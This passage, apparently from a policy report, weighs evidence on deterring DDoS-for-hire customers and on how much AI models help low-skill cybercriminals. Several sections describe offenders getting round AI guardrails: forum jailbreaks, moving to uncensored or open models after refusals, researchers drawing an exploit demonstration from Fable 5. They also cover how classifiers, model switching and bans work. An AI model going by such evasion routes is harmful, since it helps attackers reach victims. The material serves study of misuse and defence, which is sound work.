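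Someone has to fund this sustained effort. Software and drug companies have a reason to keep making undercover purchases because they lose sales to counterfeiters, but no company is in that position with booters. PayPal's campaign against booters relied on university researchers to find the accounts, and the researchers could not tell whether it would keep working once they stopped.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed an easier way to keep cutting off payments to spam shops. Foreign banks may be slow to act, and selling the goods may not be illegal in their countries. But most of the customers are in the West, and their banks could refuse certain types of payment to any bank known to serve spam shops. A few undercover orders would keep the list of banks up to date, and the researchers thought this could be done faster than a seller could open a new account. American card issuers had already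 blocked some payments for online gambling. The proposal would also have blocked some payments to legitimate sellers that shared a bank with the spam shops, and the researchers expected the politics to be difficult.

Criminal services also adapt to payment cut-offs. When PayPal became unreliable, booters taught their customers to buy Bitcoin, sometimes by linking to sites that sold it for card payments. Most booters now take cryptocurrency, so another PayPal cut-off would not have the same effect. Similarly, as brand owners complained more often, specialist firms began offering card processing designed to survive complaints. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, USENIX's summary of a talk by McCoy, describes these firms as essential to the profits of online shops selling counterfeit electronics and luxury goods. A shop that depends on one of these firms could still be cut off by it, but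 the firm makes its money by ignoring complaints.

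## Whether warnings and punishments deter users

Seizures and cut-offs make attacks harder to buy. Warnings do not target sellers, so they can be used to test whether customers are as committed as the displacement view assumes.

### The British search adverts

The idea became popular because of Google adverts that the NCA ran from December 2017 to June 2018, aimed at people aged 16 to 24. Psychologists helped design the adverts, which linked to articles on gaming websites. An NCA officer told Collier and colleagues, for their 2021 study, that a teenager who has just heard about booting is not thinking about the police until "NCA. Booting is illegal" appears at the top of the search results. The advert could therefore work even if nobody clicked on it.

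In their 2019 study, Collier and colleagues scaled attacks on British and American addresses so that each equalled 100 in June 2016. During 2017, attacks on Britain rose by 3.2 points a week and attacks on the United States by 5.3. While the adverts ran, the American rise increased to 6.8 points a week, but the British trend was almost flat, at −0.1. Attacks on Britain stayed level until August, then jumped and began to grow again. In the 2021 study, which starts the earlier period in July 2016, the change in the British trend was similar, from 2.9 to 0.1 points a week.

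The number of attacks the adverts prevented depends on how high the British index was by December 2017. If it was about 100 at the start of that year, it would have been about 266 by the end. Attacks over the next six months would then have been about 14% lower than if the old trend had continued, a reduction equal to about 7% of a year's attacks on Britain. On the most favourable estimate, the seizures of December 2018 prevented about 6% of a year's attacks worldwide. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

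The pattern of attacks is consistent with the adverts having a real effect. Attacks on the United States, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland kept rising until police closed Webstresser in April 2018. Attacks on Britain stopped growing but did not fall, which makes sense if the adverts reached mainly newcomers, since regular customers already know their booter's address and don't need to search for it.

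But this was one country, and the slopes are available for only one comparison. Subtracting the American change from the British one gives a slowdown of 4.8 points a week, but the two trends were not parallel in 2017 either, when the British index grew only 60% as fast as the American one. National totals also change a lot without any campaign. China's share of recorded attacks rose from 16% in February 2016 to 55% a year later, then fell to 12% the year after. Collier and colleagues give no margin of error for the slopes, so it is hard to judge how unusual the flat British line was.

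Other police actions in the same months probably don't explain the flat trend in attacks on Britain. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old in the vDOS case on 19 December 2017, and Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks on Britain fell by 20% for the next three weeks. But a dip at the start of a period makes the fitted line slope upwards, so it cannot explain a flat trend. The closure of Webstresser came nearer the end, when a fall could flatten the line, but it reduced attacks on the United States by more than attacks on Britain.

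### Seven more campaigns

Police in other countries copied the adverts. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven of these campaigns with a difference-in-differences design, using data on about 2.06 million attacks from the Cambridge honeypots. The Dutch police ran two campaigns in 2021, and five other countries joined a third campaign that winter. The comparison countries were Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, which ran no adverts.

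| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, January to April 2021 | +6% | −24% to +46% |
| Netherlands, August to December 2021 | +30% | +4% to +61% |
| Denmark, winter 2021–22 | −27% | −52% to +12% |
| Finland, winter 2021–22 | +14% | −41% to +121% |
| Norway, winter 2021–22 | −7% | −53% to +81% |
| Portugal, winter 2021–22 | −36% | −55% to −10% |
| Sweden, winter 2021–22 | +3% | −31% to +55% |

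The intervals are based on the standard errors that Moneva and Leukfeldt report and the number of countries in each comparison. The only two statistically significant results are a fall in attacks in Portugal and a rise in the Netherlands during the second Dutch campaign. The unweighted average of the seven estimates is a fall of about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that the campaigns did not clearly reduce attacks in the short term, and that police should not justify them on that ground alone.

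The two significant results are also shaky. The Dutch rise is measured against only four months of earlier data, which began the day after the first campaign ended. In Portugal, most estimates from a second, week-by-week model show attacks above their level in the week before the campaign, because that week was unusually quiet. Attack counts in small countries are very erratic. In Finland, the weekly model puts attacks 61% below the starting level in the twelfth week and at more than seven times that level in the thirteenth.

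Moneva and Leukfeldt chose their comparison countries partly by dropping those whose earlier trends did not match, until a test found no significant difference. This is a reasonable way to look for parallel trends, but with three or four comparison countries the test could miss a sizeable difference in trends.

Some attackers live in a different country from their victims, which makes any deterrent effect harder to see. Leaked data from one booter suggests that 48% of the attacks it launched on the Netherlands were ordered from there. If other booters are similar, adverts that stopped 30% of Dutch customers would have reduced attacks on the Netherlands by only about 14%.

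Six of the seven intervals include a fall of 14%, roughly the British figure, and five include no effect. The seven campaigns therefore did not replicate the British result, but they did not rule it out. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the original finding may not have been robust. They also point out that NCA officers were visiting potential offenders at home and running workshops for them while the British adverts ran, so the adverts may have worked only in combination with the visits, or not at all.

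Only part of the third campaign concerned DDoS attacks, because it also covered hacking and programs for controlling other people's computers. It ended early in Norway because Google suspended the police's advertising account for allegedly breaking its rules.

### Clicks and prevented attacks

The first Dutch campaign was also an experiment in wording. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022), in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*, compared four adverts over 14 weeks. Google showed them 71,475 times to people who had searched for any of 123 terms, and people clicked 4,457 times. The comparison uses only adverts that appeared at the top of the results:

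| Type of message | Headline | Times shown | Share clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | "DDoS ruins it for everyone" | 19,678 | 9.3% |
| Deterrent | "A DDoS attack is illegal" | 15,484 | 7.6% |
| Informative | "Do you want to DDoS a game?" | 12,527 | 7.0% |
| Reorienting | "Play fair; losers do DDoS" | 8,414 | 5.4% |

The social message did best. Its lead over the deterrent message, which the team had adapted from the NCA's, is too large to be due to chance alone. But Google rotated the adverts unevenly and did not assign them at random, so different kinds of searcher may have seen different messages.

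A larger problem is that clicks don't measure how many attacks were prevented. Someone who reads "A DDoS attack is illegal" and gives up has no reason to click, while someone who clicks on "Do you want to DDoS a game?" may be hoping to buy an attack. About 85% of the visitors left the campaign's web page at once. The rest, fewer than 500 people, stayed for about 17 seconds on average. They behaved the same way whether the police or an e-sports league endorsed the page. Attacks on the Netherlands were also an estimated 6% higher than expected during this campaign, so the popularity of the social message did not coincide with a visible fall in attacks.

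Many of the people who see such adverts are probably not offenders. The adverts' busiest day, 22 March 2021, coincided with a large DDoS attack in the Netherlands. Moneva and colleagues suggest that the number of times Google shows such adverts could measure attacks, but an attack in the news would also lead curious people and victims to search Google. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that the NCA had begun a second round of adverts, which also covered trojan horse programs. Google showed these 5.32 million times in just over two weeks, or about 350,000 times a day, according to figures that Moneva and Leukfeldt cite. By comparison, the booters that the FBI seized in 2022 had drawn some 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day worldwide.

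### Warnings to intruders

Criminologists have run randomised experiments with warnings, but on a different group of offenders. They set up computers that are easy to break into and show a warning banner to some of the intruders, chosen at random. The warning might be that the owner is monitoring the system or that trespassing is a crime.

In the first well-known experiment, which David Maimon and colleagues published in 2014, a warning banner did not reduce the number of first or repeat intrusions, but intruders who saw it left sooner. A 2015 replication also found shorter intrusions. Later work, which Moneva and colleagues review, is less consistent. One team found that certain messages reduced the number of sessions intruders ran at once. Others found that intruders used fewer commands, but only in the longest intrusions or for particular kinds of command. In 2020 Alexander Vetterl disputed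 even the finding that banners shorten intrusions.

Vetterl's main objection is that much of the traffic comes from bots, programs that try passwords on thousands of machines and cannot be deterred by a warning. If bots appear equally often with and without the banner, they should hide a real effect on people, not create a false one. But a script that cannot handle the banner's extra text might disconnect early, which would look like deterrence. Until researchers can reliably separate people from bots, shorter intrusions are poor evidence that the warning deterred anyone.

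The most encouraging result comes from an experiment on ordinary internet users. Researchers advertised a fake website for "barely legal" pornography and showed some visitors a warning before they entered. A deterrent message halved the number who went on to the site, according to *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021) from NSCR, the Dutch institute where Moneva works. A teenager looking for a first booter has more in common with these visitors than with an experienced hacker. However, the experiment recorded visits to only one site, and people who turned back could have gone to another.

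### Fake booters and forum posts

The NCA opened its fake booters in time for the seizures of December 2022, hoping to catch customers looking for a replacement. The police visited only a few of those who registered.

The fake sites drew 7,001 visits in about two months, according to Vu and colleagues, with a peak of 1,234 on 30 December. Most of the visits came within about a week. About 4.6% of visits to the seized domains came from Britain. At that rate, British users had been making roughly 1,000 visits a day to those booters before the seizures. The fake sites therefore drew about as many visits in two months as the real ones had drawn from Britain in a week.

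Vu and colleagues recorded 7,289 moves from seized booters to the fake sites and 6,849 in the opposite direction, so many people were still trying one address after another. The campaign may also have affected trust among people who never visited the fake sites, since the NCA revealed the deception in March 2023. But nobody has separated the campaign's effect on attacks from that of the seizures, and attacks had returned to normal by February.

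NCA staff also posted on HackForums, replying to users who asked for illegal tools. In 2018, users of booter chat channels reassured one another that the FBI "aren't interested in anyone in this server", and forum members talked mainly about how little skill the British police had. Vu and colleagues found that more of them feared arrest by 2023.

The change is probably real, but the evidence for it is a small number of posts, many of them replies to the NCA. HackForums had banned booter adverts in 2016, so the keenest customers had mostly gone elsewhere. One member who advised others to avoid DDoS sites because of the NCA's traps also said that the criminals running such sites would still make plenty of money.

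If these beliefs matter, warnings should have diminishing returns. Collier and colleagues think the British adverts worked by correcting a mistake, not by making customers weigh up the risk of prison. Newcomers thought booting was harmless and practically legal, and they had few ties to other users who might have persuaded them to carry on. An advert cannot correct that mistake for someone who already knows the law. This may be one reason later campaigns achieved less, although nobody has tested it.

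### Visits and emails

Police send emails to and visit people they have already identified, so these warnings should be more frightening than adverts. In August 2015, British police arrested six people suspected of buying attacks from Lizard Stresser and visited about 50 others who had registered there. Registration alone is not an offence in Britain, so officers only told them that DDoS attacks were illegal and could do serious damage. After the closure of Webstresser, Europol announced that 250 of its British users would receive visits or warnings.

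Evidence from offline policing gives some support to visits, since crime has fallen after in-person warnings to prolific offenders. But there is no separate estimate of their effect on booter attacks, because the 2015 visits took place before the period that Collier and colleagues modelled, and later ones coincided with adverts, arrests or takedowns.

The evidence for emails is thinner. Collier and colleagues interviewed a former booter operator who said a message from American police had persuaded them to quit. The operator thought messages would work much better than arrests, because knowing that someone is watching "scares you", especially "when it's a younger kid". This is a single case, and interviews with people who quit cannot show how many others received the same message and carried on. Most booter customers also have much less to lose than an operator by ignoring an email.

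Police have since used warnings on a far larger scale, sending more than 75,000 emails and letters to users in April 2026. Security Affairs reports that the operation uncovered 3 million criminal accounts. That is roughly one warning for every 40 accounts, though many people will have had more than one account. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, confirms the number of warnings, but that number doesn't show whether they deterred anyone. Police could test this in the next round by emailing a randomly chosen half of the users they identify and comparing how many from each half appear in the databases of booters seized later.

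### Arrests and sentences

Punishing one offender is supposed to deter others, and Collier and colleagues found that attacks fell after two court cases. Attacks worldwide were 24% below the expected level for three weeks after the vDOS sentencing of December 2017. The 40% dip before the December 2018 seizures began with the second sentencing of a man behind Mirai.

At face value, the second dip means that about 6% of a year's attacks were prevented, the same share as from the seizure of 15 domains two months later. A court hearing alone is unlikely to have had that much effect. The vDOS dip also spans Christmas, and one of the two dips does not appear in the booters' own counters.

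The severity of the punishment does not explain the pattern either. The defendant in the vDOS case received a suspended sentence, and the one in the Mirai case got six months of home confinement, community service and an order to pay $8.6 million. There was no fall after a British court sentenced the operator of Titaniumstresser, who had personally launched 594 attacks, to 24 months in April 2017. There was also no fall after the first Mirai hearing in September 2018, at which three men received probation.

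If news of a sentence deters users, attacks should fall most where the trial took place. After the vDOS sentencing in Britain, attacks fell by 20% there but by 37% in Russia and 30% in France, with no significant change in the United States, Germany or Poland. After the Mirai sentencing in the United States, the largest fall was in Poland, though it lasted two weeks, compared with seven in the United States. Collier and colleagues (2021) attribute these falls to something else, perhaps large booters being temporarily out of action, and conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. They also cite Isak Ladegaard's finding that darknet drug markets earned more after a well-publicised sentence.

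Arrests show a similar pattern. Collier and colleagues counted 45 arrests in five campaigns, and 38 of them came in three campaigns that were not followed by a significant fall in attacks. But 34 of those 38 appear to be the arrests of December 2016, mostly of suspected buyers, which came during the dip in attacks after the HackForums closure. The model could not have separated their effect from that of the closure, so it provides little evidence about whether arresting customers works. Most of the 38 arrests did not involve operators, but the operators whom Collier and colleagues interviewed said that court cases rarely made an impression on them. Those outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe, and others assumed that the people who got caught had made mistakes they themselves would avoid.

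## How much AI models help low-skill offenders

The amount of low-skill crime that an AI company's refusals and bans can prevent depends partly on *a*, the share of offences that require AI. Nobody has measured *a*. The evidence comes from forum posts, accounts that Anthropic has banned, records left on offenders' computers, and national counts of attacks. People who rely on different sources have reached different conclusions.

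The disagreement is partly about who benefits from AI. It may let beginners do things they couldn't do before, or it may let capable offenders do familiar work faster. Both can increase crime, but only the first would make AI companies a chokepoint for low-skill offenders.

### Vibercrime and the stand-alone complex

Hughes and colleagues describe one modest and one drastic way AI could change cybercrime. They call the modest one "vibercrime", after "vibe coding", which means writing software by describing it to an AI model and paying little attention to the code. In this scenario, offenders use AI for some coding and routine tasks. Skilled offenders get somewhat more done, and some people who lacked the skill to start can now do so, though they produce fragile tools they do not understand. The organisation of cybercrime hardly changes.

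The drastic scenario is the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name taken from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) do most of the work of a criminal business, and one person can buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box" much as customers now buy a booter subscription. This would be as large a change as the earlier shift from selling hacking tools to renting out services. Hughes and colleagues use the scenario to think about trends and do not predict that it will happen.

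### What forum users got from AI

To see how far either had happened, they searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from hacking forums and chat channels, for words such as "Claude", "LLM" and "vibe coding". They kept whole threads, because a reply often makes no sense without the question, and dropped threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

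The researchers read 3,203 of the threads. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics that a statistical model had identified. A small AI model running on their own computers picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. These threads were longer and more detailed, and reading only these would have made AI-assisted coding look far more common than it was. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

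Beginners got little help from coding assistants. Someone who wants a hacking tool can usually find a ready-made script, free or for sale, written by a competent programmer. Getting the same tool from an AI model requires knowing what to ask for and noticing when the answer is wrong. One forum user warned that without some knowledge of programming "you won't know what part of the code broke" (the researchers altered the wording to protect the user's identity).

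Chatbots made for criminals did no better. Until late 2024, sellers advertised "Dark AI" services that supposedly had no guardrails and extra training in crime. Most discussion of these services was requests for free access and speculation about the future, and the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. People claiming to have developed one of the services admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Newcomers also join forums for company and a sense of belonging, which a chatbot does not offer.

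Skilled users gained more than less skilled ones, mainly by saving time on ordinary programming. Many of the success stories were about day jobs or hobbies rather than crime. There was almost no discussion of using AI to run booters or botnets, and nobody was selling such automation. For booter attacks, *a* is probably close to zero.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026. From January, forum users took up Claude for coding in large numbers, as did ordinary programmers. The extended sample has 175,290 threads, which implies that new threads rose from about 2,600 to about 11,000 a month, unless the collection also began to cover more forums. But beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of the tools. Users often announced finished AI-assisted projects, then complained that they could not make money from them.

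These conclusions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They had asked the AI model to find threads in which people described how AI had helped them past a barrier, which is very close to asking whether beginners gain. It labelled 106 threads, but it chose between the detailed labels so badly that the researchers abandoned the counts. The finding about beginners therefore comes from reading threads rather than counting them. The evidence is also thinner for 2026, when the tools were at their best, at 575 threads.

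Another weakness of public forums as evidence is that successful offenders may keep quiet or talk elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues reply that anyone with a working method would have gained status by showing it off, and that sellers would by now be offering tools and tutorials, as they did with earlier innovations. This argument is persuasive for methods that a middleman can sell, but less so when an AI company sells a capable coding agent directly to anyone, because the middleman then has little to add. The researchers noticed that forum users who asked for certain kinds of automation were usually told to use the mainstream product.

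### Guardrails as friction

Hughes and colleagues are sceptical of much of the AI industry, but they found "compelling evidence" that guardrails hinder beginners. At first, forum users shared ways around the guardrails fairly easily. From late 2024 these methods became hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some users fell back on older open-weight models, which were slower, needed better equipment and gave worse results. In 2026 the methods became more elaborate, a sign that the simple ones no longer worked.

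AI most clearly helps people with no skill when they want to make fake nude images. In 2023 one forum user was selling AI-generated nudes of any woman a customer chose, for $1 each. Such services had customers, which suggests that many people could not make the images themselves. In early 2026, Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, let users make sexualised images of real people with very few restrictions, and they made so many that there were calls to ban the platform. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring how well guardrails work by tracking what sellers charge for such images. The price should fall when a mainstream product starts making them for free.

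So *a* varies widely between crimes. It is near zero for buying a DDoS attack and may be close to one for fake nudes, since few people could have made convincing ones by hand. Hughes and colleagues also found plenty of AI use in spam websites, bot accounts and romance scams. Even there, most people earned little, because so many others did the same and victims had grown wary.

### Offenders' own logs

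Biasini and colleagues (2026) at Talos, Cisco's security research arm, reached a much less favourable view of guardrails in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* AI coding tools save what the user types in logs on the user's own computer, and the researchers collected these logs from offenders' machines. Offenders did not write them for an audience, so the logs are better evidence than forum posts of how offenders use AI.

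In the logs, guardrails gave little protection. Most offenders got the models to help without any sophisticated trick, and this was true across different companies' products. When one model refused, the offender got the help from an uncensored model instead. Another model objected to a request from someone running DDoS attacks, but the attack tools already existed by then.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they observed different people at different stages. Someone who gets a refusal and gives up after five minutes leaves a short log or none, but might well complain on a forum. Someone who has installed a coding agent and worked with it for days has already overcome most obstacles. The logs therefore probably understate how many people guardrails put off. The forums may overstate it, since people ask for help when they are stuck and have less reason to post when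 a model complies. The tasks also differ. Much criminal coding looks like ordinary coding and contains nothing that would lead a model to refuse.

The studies mostly agree that what offenders achieve with AI depends on their skill. Novices in the logs made malicious programs that worked, but the programs did little and the novices could not improve them. This was still more than most beginners on forums reported. Skilled offenders built what Biasini and colleagues call "astonishing capabilities". A novice's program counts as a gain from AI only if it does something that a ready-made script would not have done, and the logs cannot show what the same person would have managed without AI.

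### The accounts Anthropic banned

Anthropic has argued that skill is becoming less important. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these users, 560 (67%) had sought help writing malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used Claude to move through a network they had already broken into, which usually takes more expertise.

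Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on what kind of offender seemed to be behind it, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues removed the part of the score that depends on skill and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

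According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users sought help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI can now carry out the later stages of an attack for people who could not do so themselves.

The data is weaker on this point than it appears, for two reasons. First, Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so a beginner who asked two clumsy questions and gave up would have been left out. The unskilled people in the data are therefore the persistent ones, which makes skill look less important than it is.

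The second reason is that the score measures how worrying an account's activity was, and Guru and colleagues warn that it does not predict whether an attack would succeed. They add its parts instead of multiplying them, so an account can score well above zero even with no known victim. Unskilled users may make much the same requests as skilled ones but gain far less from the answers, which would fit both Anthropic's figures and the Talos logs.

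Better detection may explain some of the rise in risk, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If the mix of offenders had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at finding the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones, to produce the rise from 33% to 56%. That is a large improvement for half a year, so some of the rise is probably real, but it need not come from beginners. Guru and colleagues write that more low- and mid-skill users sought help with live attacks in the second half, but their evidence is overall trends, such as a 9% rise in requests to identify accounts inside a compromised system, rather than separate figures for unskilled users.

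### Looking for unskilled attackers

Three months later, Anthropic made a stronger claim in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of its headings is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". As evidence, the report cites a state espionage operator, several criminals out for money, and a hacktivist who used stolen API keys. Each attacked many victims, at a scale that Anthropic thinks would have required a team of skilled people a year earlier.

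The best-documented of these people were not beginners. The espionage operator appears to belong to a Russian state group. The criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them ran an automated search for leaked passwords and keys across 1.8 million phone apps, and also built a shop for stolen payment cards. This person carelessly exposed the address of one of their own servers, but that doesn't show a lack of skill. The hacktivist is the most likely to have been an amateur, though political motives aren't evidence of ability either way. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, also highlights a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed ways of exploiting software flaws, which few beginners could do even with help.

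These cases do support the claim that AI replaces labour. In one of the ShinyHunters operations, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company. An experienced criminal who no longer needs a team is a serious problem, but a different one from an unskilled teenager who can now do what an expert does. Anthropic notes that the cases are "the most notable and novel" it found and are not typical misuse, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens.

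Every cyber case involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. Those safeguards may have kept offenders away, but offenders may also have found the cheaper models good enough, or used the more powerful ones undetected.

Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend. This applies to Cisco, which sells protection against attacks, and to some extent to Anthropic, whose reports advertise both the power of its models and its vigilance. But these companies also see things that outsiders cannot, and their evidence covers a period in which the models improved quickly. The forum study's finding that AI had not disrupted hacking applies to the months up to July 2026.

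### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the number of reports of unauthorised access that businesses made to Japan's data protection regulator. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
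| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

Reports were already rising in the spring, then increased fivefold from September to October. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by Nippon.com staff, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. That is plausible, but the number of reports is not enough to confirm it, because a company that discovers a break-in often cannot tell what software the intruder used, let alone how skilled they were.

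The number of reports can also rise much faster than the number of break-ins. Many companies hand their customers' data to outside services that send emails or analyse sales, and one attack on such a service affects all its clients. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes a 13 November attack on one provider that led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed a report, the attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

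In a survey covered by the same article, MM Research Institute found that breaches at such providers stayed below ten a month until the summer and began to surge in October. Some of October's 830 reports may therefore describe the same few attacks. The institute counted only 237 breaches of all kinds in November, which also suggests that the regulator receives far more reports than there are separate incidents.

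The British evidence gives less precise numbers but more detail about the attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC links the attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs written for authorised security testing in which an AI agent carries out the steps of an attack. These programs work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

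Three weeks earlier, the agency had seemed less certain. Its chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), also by Martin, adds that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the many software flaws AI was uncovering. The two statements are compatible, because the attacks reported in late November exploited weaknesses that were already known. Those attacks were also easy to detect, so they may make up a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks.

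The NCSC's account partly supports both sides. The agency describes an "uplift in capability", but also says that the tools offer nothing the typical attacker could not already obtain, and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. The main change is therefore the number of victims one attacker can try to attack. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, quoted in The Record, attributed the growing risk of large-scale attacks to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent framework.

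But these frameworks are also the closest thing yet to a crime-gang-in-a-box. Anyone can download some of them, and because they try every well-known weakness and learn from failed attempts, they demand less of the user than a chatbot that has to be told what to write. If beginners start to gain much from AI, it will probably be through software like this, and a study of forum posts that ends in July would have missed most of that gain. It is not known how many of the autumn's attackers were beginners. Investigators could find out by recording the age, criminal history and technical background of the people they arrest, and whether those people had used such a framework.

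According to the NCSC, attacks have become cheap largely because people combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Account bans cannot affect people who use open models, and they affect people who use resellers only when a developer finds the reseller.

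## Account bans and usage rules at AI companies

PayPal relied on university researchers to find the booters among its customers. An AI company needs less outside help because every request to a hosted model passes through its own computers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft use this access to enforce their rules for customers.

### From a request to a ban

AI companies' rules cover more than crime. Anthropic bans accounts for repeatedly breaking its usage policy, breaking its terms of service, or signing up in a country where it does not offer its Claude models. OpenAI (2025) lists abuses it has acted against, including scams, malicious cyber activity, covert influence operations and authoritarian governments' use of AI to control people. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its cloud service Azure, has an acceptable use policy and a code of conduct.

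Automated checks then run on the requests, mainly using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for signs of harmful requests or responses. Google combines classifiers with protections inside its Gemini models. On Anthropic's most capable public models, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains.

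A block alone is poor grounds for a ban. Suppose the classifiers trigger in 5% of sessions, one session in 10,000 comes from an offender, and the classifiers catch every offender. Only one flagged session in 500 would then be an offender's. Human investigators therefore also have to review accounts, as Anthropic's did for many of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed. They can look for patterns across many requests only if the company has kept the data. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who might have expected it to be deleted immediately.

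Some investigations start with a tip from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating the group after a lead from WhatsApp.

The penalty can be a warning, a suspension or a permanent ban. Google (2026) reports disabling the accounts behind malicious activity. Microsoft usually gives an Azure customer a chance to explain or fix the problem first, unless the abuse is severe or keeps happening. This makes sense for a company that sells mainly to businesses, because a customer may be a victim of theft or have one bad user among thousands.

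Finally, Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they share findings with other companies and the authorities where appropriate, which they decide for themselves. A count is available for child abuse material. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Most came from matching uploaded files against known images.

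### Weaker models, verified users and restricted releases

As models became better at hacking, companies began to limit what each customer could get from them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released the next model in two versions. It gave the same group Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and gave everyone Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with new classifiers.

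When a Fable 5 classifier detects a risky request about hacking, biology or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model replied. Anthropic reported that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

An offender switched to the weaker model loses only the difference in capability between the two models, which may be nothing if the task is easy. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the other models tested produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller and older models. Switching models therefore restrains skilled attackers most, because they need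 the stronger model.

The switch may still have an advantage over a refusal, because someone who gets a tolerable answer from Opus has less reason to leave. Biasini and colleagues found an offender who, after a refusal, turned to an uncensored model that no company could monitor.

The third method is verified access, in which security professionals prove who they are in return for fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 get the standard safeguards, verified defenders can do things like analyse malicious software, and a smaller group can test attacks on systems they have permission to attack. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers above ordinary use:

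| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming software flaws | organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | organisations, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government |

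Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Every tier prohibits denial-of-service attacks and extortion, so nobody can qualify for help with running a booter.

Verified access to AI models most resembles the identity checks that China introduced for .cn addresses, after which spammers bought Russian addresses instead. One domain works much like another, but a leading AI model may be better than the alternatives. Verified access therefore matters only for tasks that the alternatives do badly.

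### How a ban differs from a closed PayPal account

A ban resembles PayPal's closure of booters' accounts. The weakness of both is that the customer can try to open another account, and some booters replaced their PayPal accounts as fast as the company closed them.

The comparison fails mainly because an AI company sees every request. PayPal saw a vaguely described payment, and someone had to visit the booter's website to learn what it was for. An AI company can read a request for a malicious program and refuse to write it. It also does not have to find every account, because its classifiers apply to new accounts as well as old ones.

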